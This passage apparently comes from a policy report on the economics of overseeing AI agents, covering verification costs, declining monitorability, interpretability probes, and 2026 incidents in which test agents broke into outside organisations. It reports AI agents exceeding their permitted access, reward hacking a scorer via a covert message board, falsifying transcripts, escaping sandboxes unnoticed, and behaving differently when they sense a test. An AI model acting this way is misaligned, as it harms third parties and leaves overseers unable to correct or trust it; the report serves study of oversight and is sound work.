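Here *w* is the expert's wage, *t* is the time until the quality of the result becomes clear, and *S* is the expert's experience. A programming error can show up in milliseconds, whereas a bad investment may take years to show. Experience lowers the cost because an expert can foresee some results without waiting for them. Catalini and colleagues count the whole wait, not just the hours spent reading, because whoever approves the work remains responsible until the outcome is known. In their model, this makes work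 very expensive to verify when its results are slow to appear.

A firm uses an AI agent when the agent costs less than a person. It has the work checked when checking costs less than the firm is willing to pay. The concern is tasks that are cheap to automate but cost more to check than the firm is willing to pay. More computing power increases the number of these tasks because it lowers the cost of automation but doesn't change the cost of checking.

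A simple example shows why a firm might knowingly use AI work without checking it. An agent drafts contracts for £1 each, replacing a junior lawyer who charged £200 and made no mistakes. One draft in 100 contains an error that does £20,000 of damage, which averages £200 per contract. Half of the damage falls on the client's trading partners. A senior lawyer could find every error for £150 per contract.

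| Type of check | Firm's gain per contract | Society's gain per contract |
|---|---|---|
| None | £99 | −£1 |
| Senior lawyer | £49 | £49 |
| AI reviewer that costs £2 and finds 80% of errors | £177 | £157 |
| AI reviewer that costs £2 and finds 20% of errors | £117 | £37 |

Here the firm bears the client's half of the loss. If only a human can do the check, the firm skips it, although society would be £50 better off with it. If the firm had to pay for all the damage, it would hire the senior lawyer. This is why Catalini and colleagues expect experts to check work mainly where liability is high, as in healthcare and finance, and firms elsewhere to check samples or nothing.

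They also expect human checking to become scarcer. People become experts partly by doing routine work, and agents are taking over that work, so fewer juniors will gain the experience needed to check an agent later. In the formula, *S* falls and *c* rises. Realistic simulations could replace some of the lost experience, but somebody has to pay for them. Experts who check agents also produce corrections that developers can use to train the next agents, which makes still more work cheap to automate.

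The model does not estimate any of these costs from data, but some figures from AI companies fit its account of growing output. The Russian business outlet Инк reports on a letter that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, sent to the prime minister in November 2026. It says the average OpenAI researcher now directs agents that do nearly six eight-hour days of work each day, up from about half a day at the start of the year. The institute warned that if AI produces more code and experiments than people can check, companies will have to hand the checking to other AI systems.

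At the prices OpenAI charges customers, those agents cost about twice as much in September as the researchers' pay, excluding shares. This works out to roughly a third of a researcher's daily pay for each day of agent work. At that price, a company could add a 1% classifier without much effect on its budget.

The AI reviewer in the contract example changes the firm's choice. It costs £2 and prevents £80 of the firm's own expected loss, so the firm would buy it without being told to. Even the poor reviewer, which finds only 20% of errors, is better for society than no check, although worse than the senior lawyer.

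Catalini and colleagues call this kind of checking an illusion, because an AI reviewer may share the blind spots of the model it checks. In their model, checking by AI raises the amount of work that *appears* verified while the agents' actual alignment gets worse. A firm that believes its reviewer finds 80% of errors when it finds only 20% may dismiss its senior lawyers or give the agent larger contracts. The warning is fair, but their model treats human checking as reliable, even though the 1,053 human testers approved most of the dangerous commands they were shown.

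Some work is also much easier to check than to do. Catalini and colleagues accept that people can safely use AI to find a mathematical proof, because they can confirm the proof is correct without knowing how the AI found it. For such tasks, more computing power makes checking cheaper too. Their argument is strongest for work such as corporate strategy, where even an AI reviewer would have to wait years to learn whether the advice was good.

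### Models that are harder to monitor

The price of a reviewer matters less if the reviewer stops finding problems. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines *monitorability* as how well people can tell, from an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. AISI tests the monitorability of new models before their release. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (December 2026) reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

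Models need to write down less of their reasoning than they used to, which leaves less evidence for a monitor that reads their chain of thought. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 凤凰网, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without any written working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes.

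Newer models can also control what they write in their reasoning. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports that Astra complied about 61% of the time when OpenAI instructed it to alter its reasoning in some way, compared with about 16% for GPT-5.6 Sol and less than 2% for GPT-5.5 Thinking, both earlier OpenAI models. AISI found a similar trend, although models still struggled to keep this up over very long stretches of reasoning. The models in these tests were told to alter their reasoning, so the results do not show how often they do it in ordinary use.

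In a third set of tests, AISI told models to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor read only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. The 45% excludes runs in which the model refused to try, which made up 64% of all its runs. A newer model that AISI did not identify escaped without raising an alarm in 32% of its attempts, so the rate has not risen with every new model. The monitor caught nearly every escape that needed the most complicated actions.

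AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) argues that oversight matters more than before because developers cannot yet guarantee how their agents will behave. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially when bad behaviour is hard to hide or needs long reasoning. But it saw no sign that the decline in monitorability would reverse by itself, which suggests that firms will have to pay more for the same protection.

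In the example, suppose a new model makes the company's monitor catch five harmful actions a day instead of eight. The system is then worth its cost only if each action caught would have cost the company at least £200, up from £125. The company might get back to eight by setting its models to flag more, so that people review 400 cases a day. The reviewers would then cost £2,400 a day and the whole system £2,800, which would raise the minimum to £350 per action. Cheaper AI reviewers would hardly help, because nearly all of the extra cost is human time.

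A company could also choose an agent that is easier to monitor. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a study by OpenAI, found that reading a model's reasoning works better than watching its actions alone, and that longer reasoning is usually easier to monitor. According to Инк, OpenAI also found that a smaller model that writes out long reasoning can sometimes match a more powerful model that writes out little. The smaller model is easier to monitor but needs more computing power and may be slower.

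This is an alignment tax, and it could easily exceed the cost of the monitor. If longer reasoning raised the example company's £50,000 daily computing bill by 10%, the extra £5,000 would be five times the whole monitoring budget. Price competition discourages this spending. Инк reports that OpenAI's researchers link the loss of transparency partly to efforts to save computing, alongside changes in training and model design. A deployer that picks the fastest and cheapest agent may therefore get one that is harder to monitor, which the price doesn't reflect.

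OpenAI is looking at alternatives, including probes, that depend less on written reasoning. In the meantime, companies may misread their own monitoring results. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, the monitor raised about half as many serious misalignment flags for Astra as for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra may have behaved better, or the monitor may have missed more, and the number of flags alone isn't enough to tell which. A company that sees its alerts fall by half will probably assume that its agents have improved, which gives it a reason to cut its monitoring budget even if the agents are doing as much harm as before.

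## What interpretability tools add

A company may not be able to tell from reading more transcripts whether fewer alerts mean better-behaved agents or a weaker monitor. Investigators of the July break-in at Hugging Face had little except transcripts to work from. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, reports that METR, a non-profit evaluator, and Redwood Research used about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. The agents had looked for ways to edit these records. METR found small falsifications in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated and could not rule out that it had missed better ones.

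Henry searched METR's 91 pages and OpenAI's 51 for the words "activation", "interpretability" and "mechanistic", and found none. Apparently nobody examined the model's internals during the incident. METR could not query the model afterwards, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either. Examining the internals may not have been necessary, because OpenAI says its monitor for written reasoning, had it been running, would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in. Interpretability adds most where the model's text is misleading, or where reading all of it costs too much.

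### How a probe works

Most of the interpretability that companies use in live products consists of probes. A language model turns each *token*, meaning a word or a piece of one, into a long list of numbers, and computes a new list at each of its layers. These numbers are the model's *activations*. Building and running a probe takes four steps:

1. Collect and label examples with and without the thing to be detected, such as requests for help with a cyberattack and innocent questions about security.
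2. Run the model on every example and record the activations at one layer, often near the middle.
3. Train a small classifier to tell the two groups apart from the recordings. The model itself does not change.
4. Apply the classifier while the model serves users, and raise an alarm when the score passes a threshold.

The simplest probe learns one weight for each number in the list. It multiplies each number by its weight, adds up the results, and averages over the whole text. If *x*₁ to *x*ₙ are the lists for the *n* tokens and *w* is the list of weights, then

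score = (*w*·*x*₁ + *w*·*x*₂ + … + *w*·*x*ₙ)/*n*

A probe adds little computation because the model has to compute the activations anyway. Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, has about 8 billion parameters and produces 4,096 numbers per token at each layer. Running it takes roughly 8 billion multiplications per token, and the simplest probe adds 4,096, or about one for every two million. Running a second model of similar ability on the same text could double the computation.

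Bau Lab's *Tutorial*, a guide to interpretability methods, warns that a probe can establish that a model's activations contain some information, but not that the model uses it. To find out whether it does, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the model's behaviour changes. A probe might also be too broad. A retailer's probe for broken refund rules, for example, might respond to any conversation about refund rules.

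### Google's probes for Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes how Google DeepMind developed probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The findings informed the probes Google now runs in Gemini. Rohin Shah, who co-wrote the paper, had expected in 2019 that more capable models would be easier to interpret.

Long prompts caused the most trouble. Suppose a user's request for an attack takes up 20 tokens that score 5 each, and every other token scores −1. In a prompt of 100 tokens, the average is 0.2, so a probe with its threshold at zero flags it. If the user hides the same 20 tokens in 100,000 tokens of harmless code, the average falls to almost −1. In Google's tests, the simple averaging probe missed 99% of attacks in long prompts.

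A probe that looks only at the highest-scoring tokens has the opposite problem. It raises more false alarms on longer prompts because they give it more chances to be wrong. One such design caught every attack in the long prompts but also flagged 82% of the harmless ones. The researchers chose a probe that scores each run of ten tokens and keeps the highest score. They trained it only on short prompts, since training an earlier design on long ones cost 22 times as much.

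The table compares this probe with three Gemini models that read the prompt as text. The overall error weights a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack.

| Detector | Ordinary prompts wrongly flagged | Attacks missed in long prompts | Disguised attacks missed | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 6.1% | 20.7% | 2.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2% | 13.4% | 33.9% | 2.2% |
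| Chosen probe | 0.7% | 3.0% | 42.5% | 2.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.7% | 55.4% | 41.8% | 3.7% |
| Simple averaging probe | 1.1% | 99.1% | 47.6% | 6.2% |

The chosen probe performed nearly as well as the two best text reviewers at less than one ten-thousandth of their cost. It did worst on attacks that another model had disguised as stories, missing about twice as many of these as Flash did. When the probe classified the clear cases and passed only the doubtful ones to Flash, the pair made fewer errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. The margins of error are wide, so more data could change this ranking.

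A detector this cheap to run costs more in false alarms than in computing. On a million ordinary prompts a day, the probe would wrongly flag 7,000 and Flash 3,000. If each wrongly blocked customer costs Google even 5p in goodwill, the probe's 4,000 extra false alarms cost it £200 a day. That could pay for a good deal of text review, which is one reason to let Flash take the doubtful cases.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* gives the view of one of the Gemini researchers that a language model is usually better than a probe for classification. Probes make more sense when cost matters a lot, when nobody can trust what the monitored model writes, or when a model has the relevant knowledge but no prompt brings it out.

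### Sparse autoencoders and the Rakuten filter

A probe detects only what somebody thought to label, whereas a *sparse autoencoder* produces an inventory of what a model's activations contain without needing labels. It is a small network trained to convert the activations into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero for any given text, and to reconstruct the activations from that list. Ideally each entry in the list, called a *feature*, corresponds to one recognisable concept, such as a street address, and people can name it by reading the texts that activate it.

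Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* describes a product that combines the two. Rakuten, a Japanese technology group, wanted to remove names, addresses, phone numbers and e-mail addresses from customers' messages before its AI agents processed them. Goodfire, an American company that sells interpretability tools, passed each message through Llama 3.1 8B, used a sparse autoencoder to turn the 4,096 activations into 32,768 features, and trained a probe on the features.

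To protect customers' privacy, Goodfire trained the probe on invented messages. It worked well on real ones, and much better than probes trained on the raw activations. Its accuracy was comparable to that of GPT-5 Mini and Claude Opus 4.1, which cost about 10 and 500 times as much. On a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, the probe scored 96%. The same Llama model scored 51% when Goodfire prompted it to find the personal data, so the model evidently encoded information that prompting did not extract.

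Goodfire's probe compared less favourably with DeBERTa, an older and much smaller language model that Goodfire trained for this one task. DeBERTa matched the probe at marking exactly where each piece of personal data began and ended, and beat it when a partial match was enough. Goodfire accepts that such a model is sometimes the better choice, and a company that needs only one filter might not need interpretability. Probes have an advantage when a company wants to detect something else as well, because it can add another probe at almost no extra running cost, whereas it would have to retrain a specialised model or run a second one beside it.

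The result surprised Goodfire, because most earlier studies had found that sparse autoencoders did no better than ordinary probes. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes other disappointing results. Different teams that mapped the same model found different features. A feature that researchers had named "God" could respond to text unrelated to religion. Attempts to use the maps as lie detectors generally did no better than simpler methods.

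Nick Cammarata of Goodfire has since argued that models are more readable than these failures suggested. In preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of neurons' responses served one main function. In *I Can See Everything*, thezvi considers the result important but oversold, partly because people compared it with a much lower figure that came from a different kind of measurement. Cammarata also thinks larger models are easier to read, which is close to what Shah predicted.

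### Who can look inside

A deployer that reaches a model through an interface receives only text, so it can't probe the model's activations. Rakuten's filter works around this with a *sidecar*, a small open-weight Llama model that reads the same messages as the main model. This loses part of a probe's cost advantage, because the deployer has to run Llama just for the filter. The filter also has access only to the sidecar's activations, so it can detect a phone number in a customer's message but not whether the main model represents a refund as against the rules.

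A company that runs downloadable weights on its own computers can probe the working model directly, if it has the skills. This is difficult with large models. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale*, which describes recording activations from a trillion-parameter model, explains that such models have more complicated designs, reason over many steps and use outside tools.

Goodfire now sells some of this expertise as software. Its platform, Silico, includes an AI agent that plans and runs experiments on a customer's model. The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico* gives the price as $1,000 per user per month, or $60,000 a year for a team of five. A custom project with Goodfire's own researchers can easily cost more than a million dollars, which a bank might pay but a two-person travel agency would not. A company that chose an open-weight model so it could inspect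 the internals might also have to give up a more capable closed model, which would be an alignment tax.

Most deployers therefore depend on the developer's own probes, such as those in Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, and cannot check how well those probes work.

### Looking for hidden aims

A model has a hidden aim if it pursues a goal that its developer didn't intend and that its behaviour in tests doesn't reveal. Probes are badly suited to finding hidden aims because they are trained on labelled examples, which nobody can collect for an aim they don't know about.

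OpenAI's new monitoring system, which it described on 29 October 2026, allows for this weakness. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions* reports that probes screen much of the activity, and AI reviewers and investigators then examine what the probes flag. OpenAI also sends the reviewers a random 5% of the activity that the probes pass, because it is still testing whether probes catch unfamiliar kinds of misalignment, according to Diario TI's Spanish-language report *OpenAI*. If the probes missed every case of some new behaviour, a 5% sample would have about an even chance of including at least one case after 14 occurrences, and a 95% chance after 59. For its own coding agents and the training of its most advanced models, OpenAI skips the probes and has an AI reviewer check the activity.

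Developers also look inside models before releasing them. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents a tool that Anthropic used on Claude Opus 4.6. One copy of the model learns to describe activations in ordinary words, and a second copy learns to rebuild the activations from the description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activations are close to the originals, so the description has to carry much of the same information.

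The tool revealed cases in which Opus 4.6 seemed to believe that it was being tested but did not write this down. A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in real use, and a monitor that reads only text would miss the difference. Henry similarly argues that testing fails on a model that behaves well only when watched, but that reading the model's internal activity would not obviously fail. Anthropic also had AI agents investigate a model that researchers had deliberately made misaligned. Agents with the tool outperformed those without it, and could succeed even without seeing the data that had made the model misaligned.

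These descriptions are hard to verify. Training rewards a description for helping to reconstruct the activations, so a false statement could survive if it didn't make the reconstruction worse. Anthropic confirmed its findings about Opus 4.6 with other methods. With the deliberately misaligned model, the researchers already knew the right answer and could check the agents' conclusions against it. That check isn't possible for a model whose aims are unknown, and if a search finds nothing, the tool may have missed something. Google DeepMind's interpretability team wrote in December 2025, in a passage Henry quotes, that most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours", such as those of agents that reason at length in complicated settings.

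### Whether profit will pay for it

Some AI entrepreneurs expect companies to fund safety work because some of it also improves their products. They call an investment an *alignment windfall* if it helps align very capable AI and also raises the company's profits within about a year. The standard example is training a model on people's ratings of its answers. Nathan Labenz, who tested an early version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training, found it "totally amoral", and it once suggested targeted assassination as a way to slow AI progress. OpenAI could hardly have sold that version, so the training made the model both safer and more valuable. But training on users' ratings probably also contributed to GPT-4o's tendency to flatter users.

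Investors have funded interpretability for similar reasons. Goodfire raised $150 million in February 2026 at a valuation of $1.25 billion, according to SVDaily's *AI Research Lab Goodfire Scores $125 Million* (2026), though the headline gives a smaller sum. Public failures also help the field attract money. Inc. Russia reports that Eric Ho, Goodfire's chief executive, called incidents like the July break-in a turning point for the industry.

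Customers mostly spend this money on getting better models. Goodfire's *Build AI models the way you write software* advertises Silico as a way to debug failures, find faults in training and get more out of less data. Goodfire's *Understand and debug your AI model* reports that one correction method cost about 90 times less per intervention than using a language model as the judge, with no loss on standard benchmarks. The company has also worked on scientific models, and found a new class of possible markers for Alzheimer's disease by studying one of them. None of this work requires finding out whether a general-purpose model has hidden aims.

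Goodfire's work on cheating is closer to alignment. In November 2026 it described an experiment in which models were told to solve maths puzzles without opening a file that contained the answers. Ordinary training taught them to open it almost every time. According to Booth's *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior*, cheating fell sharply when Goodfire used a probe to penalise it during training. Customers dislike cheating, so a developer could profit from the method, but Goodfire has tried it only on models about 1/300 the size of the most advanced ones. There is also a risk, absent from ordinary debugging, that a model trained this way might learn to cheat in ways the probe doesn't detect, and the developer would then lose the probe as a monitor as well.

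Firms have much less reason to pay for a deeper search. Suppose a study of a model's aims costs £5 million and has a 1% chance of preventing a £1 billion disaster. It prevents £10 million of harm on average, so society should want it. But a developer that would bear only a quarter of the damage saves just £2.5 million on average, so it declines the study. It could not easily recover the rest of the cost from customers, who cannot tell a thorough search from a superficial one. Rakuten, by contrast, benefits from its filter with every message.

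The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, looked for this pattern in the safety research that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. It sorted the papers by approach and considered how much reason companies had to pursue each. Interpretability was among the better-covered approaches. The institute found no papers on *AI control*, meaning methods that keep a system safe even if the model is working against its operators. It also expected companies to do too little research on models deliberately made misaligned for study, partly because alarming results could lead to regulation. But companies could also have a reason to do this research, since a company that tried hard to produce a dangerous model and failed would have evidence that alignment is easier than people fear.

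Later evidence fits the institute's predictions only in part. Anthropic's 2026 audit work used a deliberately misaligned model, and OpenAI's new monitors are a form of AI control, though OpenAI expanded them considerably after its agents broke into another company. Strauss and colleagues, in their larger count, also found few company papers on high-stakes problems with deployed models. But such counts measure effort poorly, because a cheap study counts as much as an expensive one.

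Commercial interpretability work can still make unprofitable work cheaper. Goodfire plans special prices and grants for safety researchers to use Silico. Anthropic has released the code for its describing tool and trained versions for popular open models. Outside researchers can use these to search open-weight models for hidden aims at their own expense, but they need the developer's permission to search a closed model.

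## What AI developers have done without being made to

AI developers employed safety researchers, monitored some of their own systems and published safety policies for years before any statute required it. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 tested those efforts. OpenAI and outside investigators later published long accounts of the break-in, which describe the safeguards that were and were not running at the time.

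### The warnings at OpenAI

The agents that broke in were taking a cybersecurity test. OpenAI wanted to measure the limits of its models' abilities, so it ran them without the filters that stop customers from using its products for hacking and relied on a sandbox to contain them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the company already used AI monitors to read the reasoning of most of its internal coding agents and of models in many of its most advanced training runs, but had not extended this monitoring to these tests.

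Staff saw signs of trouble well before the break-in, according to OpenAI's technical report:

- In late May, a team noticed an agent using an improvised message board, where agents that were supposed to work separately exchanged notes. The team also saw cases of forbidden internet access.
- On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, which staff traced to one of the tests. The staff on call advised that the test could continue.
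- On 5 July, after the agents had overloaded an internal service, staff found that the agents had also taken control of it. They blocked the route the agents had used, and testing resumed two days later. The leaders handling the problem did not realise how significant the agents' communication was.
- Between 11 and 13 July, agents broke into Hugging Face, which announced the breach on the 16th. OpenAI got in touch the next day, as a customer, to find out whether its own data was affected.
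- On 19 July, another alert pointed to odd activity inside OpenAI's systems. Investigators connected it to Hugging Face on the 20th, and OpenAI disclosed its role on the 21st.

OpenAI's own interest should have been reason enough to act on the earlier signs, because the agents were attacking it too. By 19 July they had administrator access to one of its research clusters, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that they could read 956 stored secrets. OpenAI seems to have underestimated its own loss. The alert that led to the discovery concerned OpenAI's systems and came about a week after the agents had entered Hugging Face's. A company watches its own computers most closely, so it can take longer to notice harm to others.

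METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), carried out with Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. Their main goal was to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. Many had impossible tasks. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed were among those 198.

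This was reward hacking, and it grew out of persistence, a trait that customers pay for. OpenAI considers persistence crucial for complex work, but it found that agents with more room to reason were more likely to join the message board. Some of its training had also rewarded models for getting around obstacles in unintended ways. Demand for persistent agents can therefore work against alignment unless developers also teach them when to stop. OpenAI says it is expanding training that rewards models for recognising a broken task and stopping safely.

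The outside investigation had limits. Three investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises, four more than planned, because OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them more data. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI set the scope, which excluded its response to the incident, so the account of the missed warnings comes from OpenAI alone. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report. METR acknowledged that it considered whether the report might discourage developers from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some drafting decisions, but it stands by its conclusions.

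OpenAI afterwards announced, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), that it had paused reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold. The company now monitors all reinforcement learning and testing in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. If staff receive an alert of the highest severity and cannot rule out danger within 30 minutes, they are expected to pause the activity.

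This monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing used by the work it covers. At that rate, the company in the earlier example, which spends £50,000 a day running its agents, would pay £10,000 a day for AI monitoring instead of £300. It would break even only if each harmful action it stopped would otherwise have cost about £1,340. OpenAI evidently expects to prevent much larger losses than that. It was responding both to the incident and to early evidence that Astra, its next model, might be dangerously good at hacking.

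### Products, internal agents and tests

Anthropic's tests had a similar gap. On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic began searching the records of its own cybersecurity tests. By the next day it had found three incidents in which Claude had broken into real organisations' systems, which it describes in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but they were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the contractor that built the tests.

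The earliest of these incidents dated from April, and a later search found a fourth from January. Anthropic managed to reach two of the three organisations affected in the first group, and neither had noticed anything. Nobody outside was going to complain, so Anthropic had felt no consequences. Once a rival's disclosure gave it a reason to look, it found three of the four in only about a day.

Anthropic publicly corrected its first explanation of the incidents, which had been more favorable to its product. In July it described them as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, saying that Claude had believed the targets were part of the exercise. After investigating further, it concluded in September that its models had been reckless and had tended to explain away evidence that the targets were real. It regretted relying on what Claude had written about its own beliefs, and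 blamed that mistake on its hurry to disclose the incidents.

Both companies say the safeguards on their products would have helped. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack outside systems could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's standing instructions and surrounding software. Anthropic found that the filters on one of its released models would have blocked its three main incidents, and that the auto mode classifier would have blocked two of them. The companies ran these checks themselves, after the incidents. OpenAI had also used what it learned from the incident to improve its reasoning monitor, so the July version might have done worse. One type of monitor that Anthropic added afterwards would still have missed the most serious incident, because it accepted the model's written claim that everything was simulated.

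Products were therefore better protected than tests, though OpenAI and Anthropic both monitored their internal coding agents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that "what this work missed was evaluations", especially those run by outside partners. Anthropic had watched some high-risk tests live, but for most it had checked only a sample of the records afterwards.

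Developers had a technical reason to remove some safeguards, since a filter that blocks hacking would spoil a test of hacking ability. But a monitor that only alerts staff when an agent leaves the sandbox would not change the score. The pattern fits the companies' incentives better than it fits this technical reason. Customers complain when a product misbehaves, and the developer loses its own work when an internal coding agent deletes files, but the tests mostly harmed strangers. This evidence is only suggestive because there were so few incidents, and OpenAI's own losses show that a company can also fail to protect itself.

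Google DeepMind started with its internal agents. In a plan published on 18 June, about three weeks before the break-in, it proposed treating them like employees who might turn against the company. Shah and Flynn (2026) explain in *Securing the future of AI agents* that trusted AI systems would review an agent's reasoning and actions. A delayed review would be enough for actions that do little harm and can be undone, but the system would have to block the most dangerous actions before they happened. Google DeepMind would judge its monitoring by the share of activity it covers, the share of bad behaviour it catches, and the time it takes to respond.

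A prototype had already reviewed a million coding tasks. Most of the events it flagged came from agents that had misunderstood their instructions or were too eager to finish the job. Google used what it learned to build a live monitor for Gemini Spark, one of its AI agents, so its internal monitoring also benefited a product. But the announcement includes no results for any of the three measures. Four Flynn, the company's head of security, told Kahn (2026), in *Google DeepMind unveils plan to protect itself*, that "a significant amount" was in place and under way, which is hard to check.

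### What developers spend on safety

Figures on safety spending are scarce and hard to compare. Fortune (2026) asked outside experts what OpenAI had spent investigating the July incident, and the companies have released a few numbers.

| Figure | Date | Source | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy | From April 2026 | Anthropic | Temporary, and only partly about misbehaving AI |
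| Monitoring adds about 20% to the computing used by the work it covers | August 2026 | OpenAI | An estimate, which varies between tasks and is not a share of all computing |
| $4 million to $15 million of computing to investigate the July incident | August 2026 | Fortune | Outsiders' guess, which leaves out staff and delays |
| 4% of five companies' papers on safety and reliability dealt with high-stakes problems of models in use | Papers since 2020 | Strauss and colleagues | Leaves out unpublished work and counts small and large studies equally |

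None of these figures shows what share of a developer's budget goes to safety, or whether that share grows as its models become more dangerous.

Anthropic's actions in early 2026 are better evidence about incentives, because most of them came before the July disclosures. In February it threw away three days of training after it saw signs of reward hacking. By spring it was producing training exercises faster than it could check them, so in April it froze changes to them for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of the exercises it was using for problems such as broken tasks and rewards for cheating, and put them back only once they were fixed. The 150 engineers moved at around the same time, and Anthropic's product teams stopped work on most new features.

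These were real sacrifices, but they also protected the business. A model that learns to cheat is a worse product, and better security makes the model harder for a rival or a hostile government to steal. The April effort did not cover the tests in which Claude was breaking into other organisations.

Employees may press a developer harder on safety than its customers do. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that several of OpenAI's senior safety staff had recently left, including Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems. Andrew Freedman, who runs the non-profit Fathom, argued that more researchers would have left if OpenAI had not paused training. Good AI researchers are hard to replace, and some care about harm to strangers, so the risk of losing them can give a developer a reason to prevent harm that its customers would ignore.

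### Promises under competition

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, contained the industry's best-known voluntary commitment. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of dangerous capability. Anthropic dropped this commitment in February 2026 and presented the change as part of a wider update that would also make its decisions more transparent (Anthropic, 2026).

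Anthropic's main reason was competition. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that one-sided commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as Semafor reported. In the new policy, quoted by PC Gamer, Anthropic argues that if one developer paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. The company also pointed out that governments had come to favour competitiveness and growth, according to Firstpost.

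Another reason is that the original policy created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that Anthropic's systems lacked dangerous capabilities, according to Holden Karnofsky, who helped design it. Finding such capabilities could have forced a very expensive slowdown. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* reports that Karnofsky doesn't believe Anthropic gave in to this pressure. But any strict promise that a company enforces on itself gives the company a reason not to look too hard for danger.

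The argument from competition is sound only if the developer would want to pause when its rivals did too. Suppose a pause costs a developer £100 million in delays, and another £400 million in lost customers if its rival doesn't pause. If the pause prevents £200 million of the developer's own expected losses, the developer gains £100 million if the rival also pauses and loses £300 million if it pauses alone. An agreement that each company could verify would solve the problem. But if most of the harm falls on other people, and the pause saves the developer only £50 million, it would prefer not to pause even if its rival did. An agreement between the companies would then fail unless something else made them bear more of the harm.

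Other developers have also fallen short of their commitments, according to Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project, a group that campaigns for AI companies to keep their promises. In August 2025, xAI set a limit of 50% on how often a model it released could lie in a standard test. A week later it released a model that lied 71.9% of the time, arguing that the limit did not apply to a coding model. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex without clearly having in place the safeguards that its Preparedness Framework seemed to require. OpenAI called the wording ambiguous and said the safeguards were meant only for models that could also work independently for long periods. That month, Google released a much improved version of a Gemini model and relied at first on risk tests of its predecessor, though it later said it had run additional safety tests.

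In August 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down. OpenAI delayed Astra, as its framework required, and Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests that no leading developer had previously committed to slowing one of its own models over hacking risks. On 14 August, Anthropic said its safeguards made it unnecessary to pause its most capable models. Four days later, OpenAI announced its two-week pause. On 31 August, Anthropic, which had dropped its promise to pause six months earlier, disclosed that it had paused the riskier parts of its own training for several weeks.

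The pauses were short and covered only part of the companies' work. Each company also chose when to start and stop, so neither pause shows what the company would do if a rival were about to overtake it. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that more than 1,100 employees of four leading developers had signed a letter asking the American government to help create a way to slow AI development if needed. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. One would expect this from companies that would slow down together but not alone, although endorsing a letter commits them to little while no such mechanism exists.

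Anthropic has faced the strongest public criticism. On 18 November, academics and others signed a statement calling it "not a safe AI company", organised by the non-profit Center for AI Safety. They objected that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers cited the February change. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* reports that the signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want faster AI progress. The center's newsletter, *AISN #86*, counted more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November. Yet Gallagher considers the original policy the strongest commitment any leading developer had made. If a company attracts more criticism for withdrawing a strong promise than its rivals for never making one, other developers will have a reason to promise less.

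### What the law may explain

The safety policies of 2023 to 2025 came before any of the AI statutes described earlier, although governments applied some pressure. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, leading developers promised to publish safety frameworks and follow them. There was no penalty for breaking the promise, and xAI published the full version of its framework six months late.

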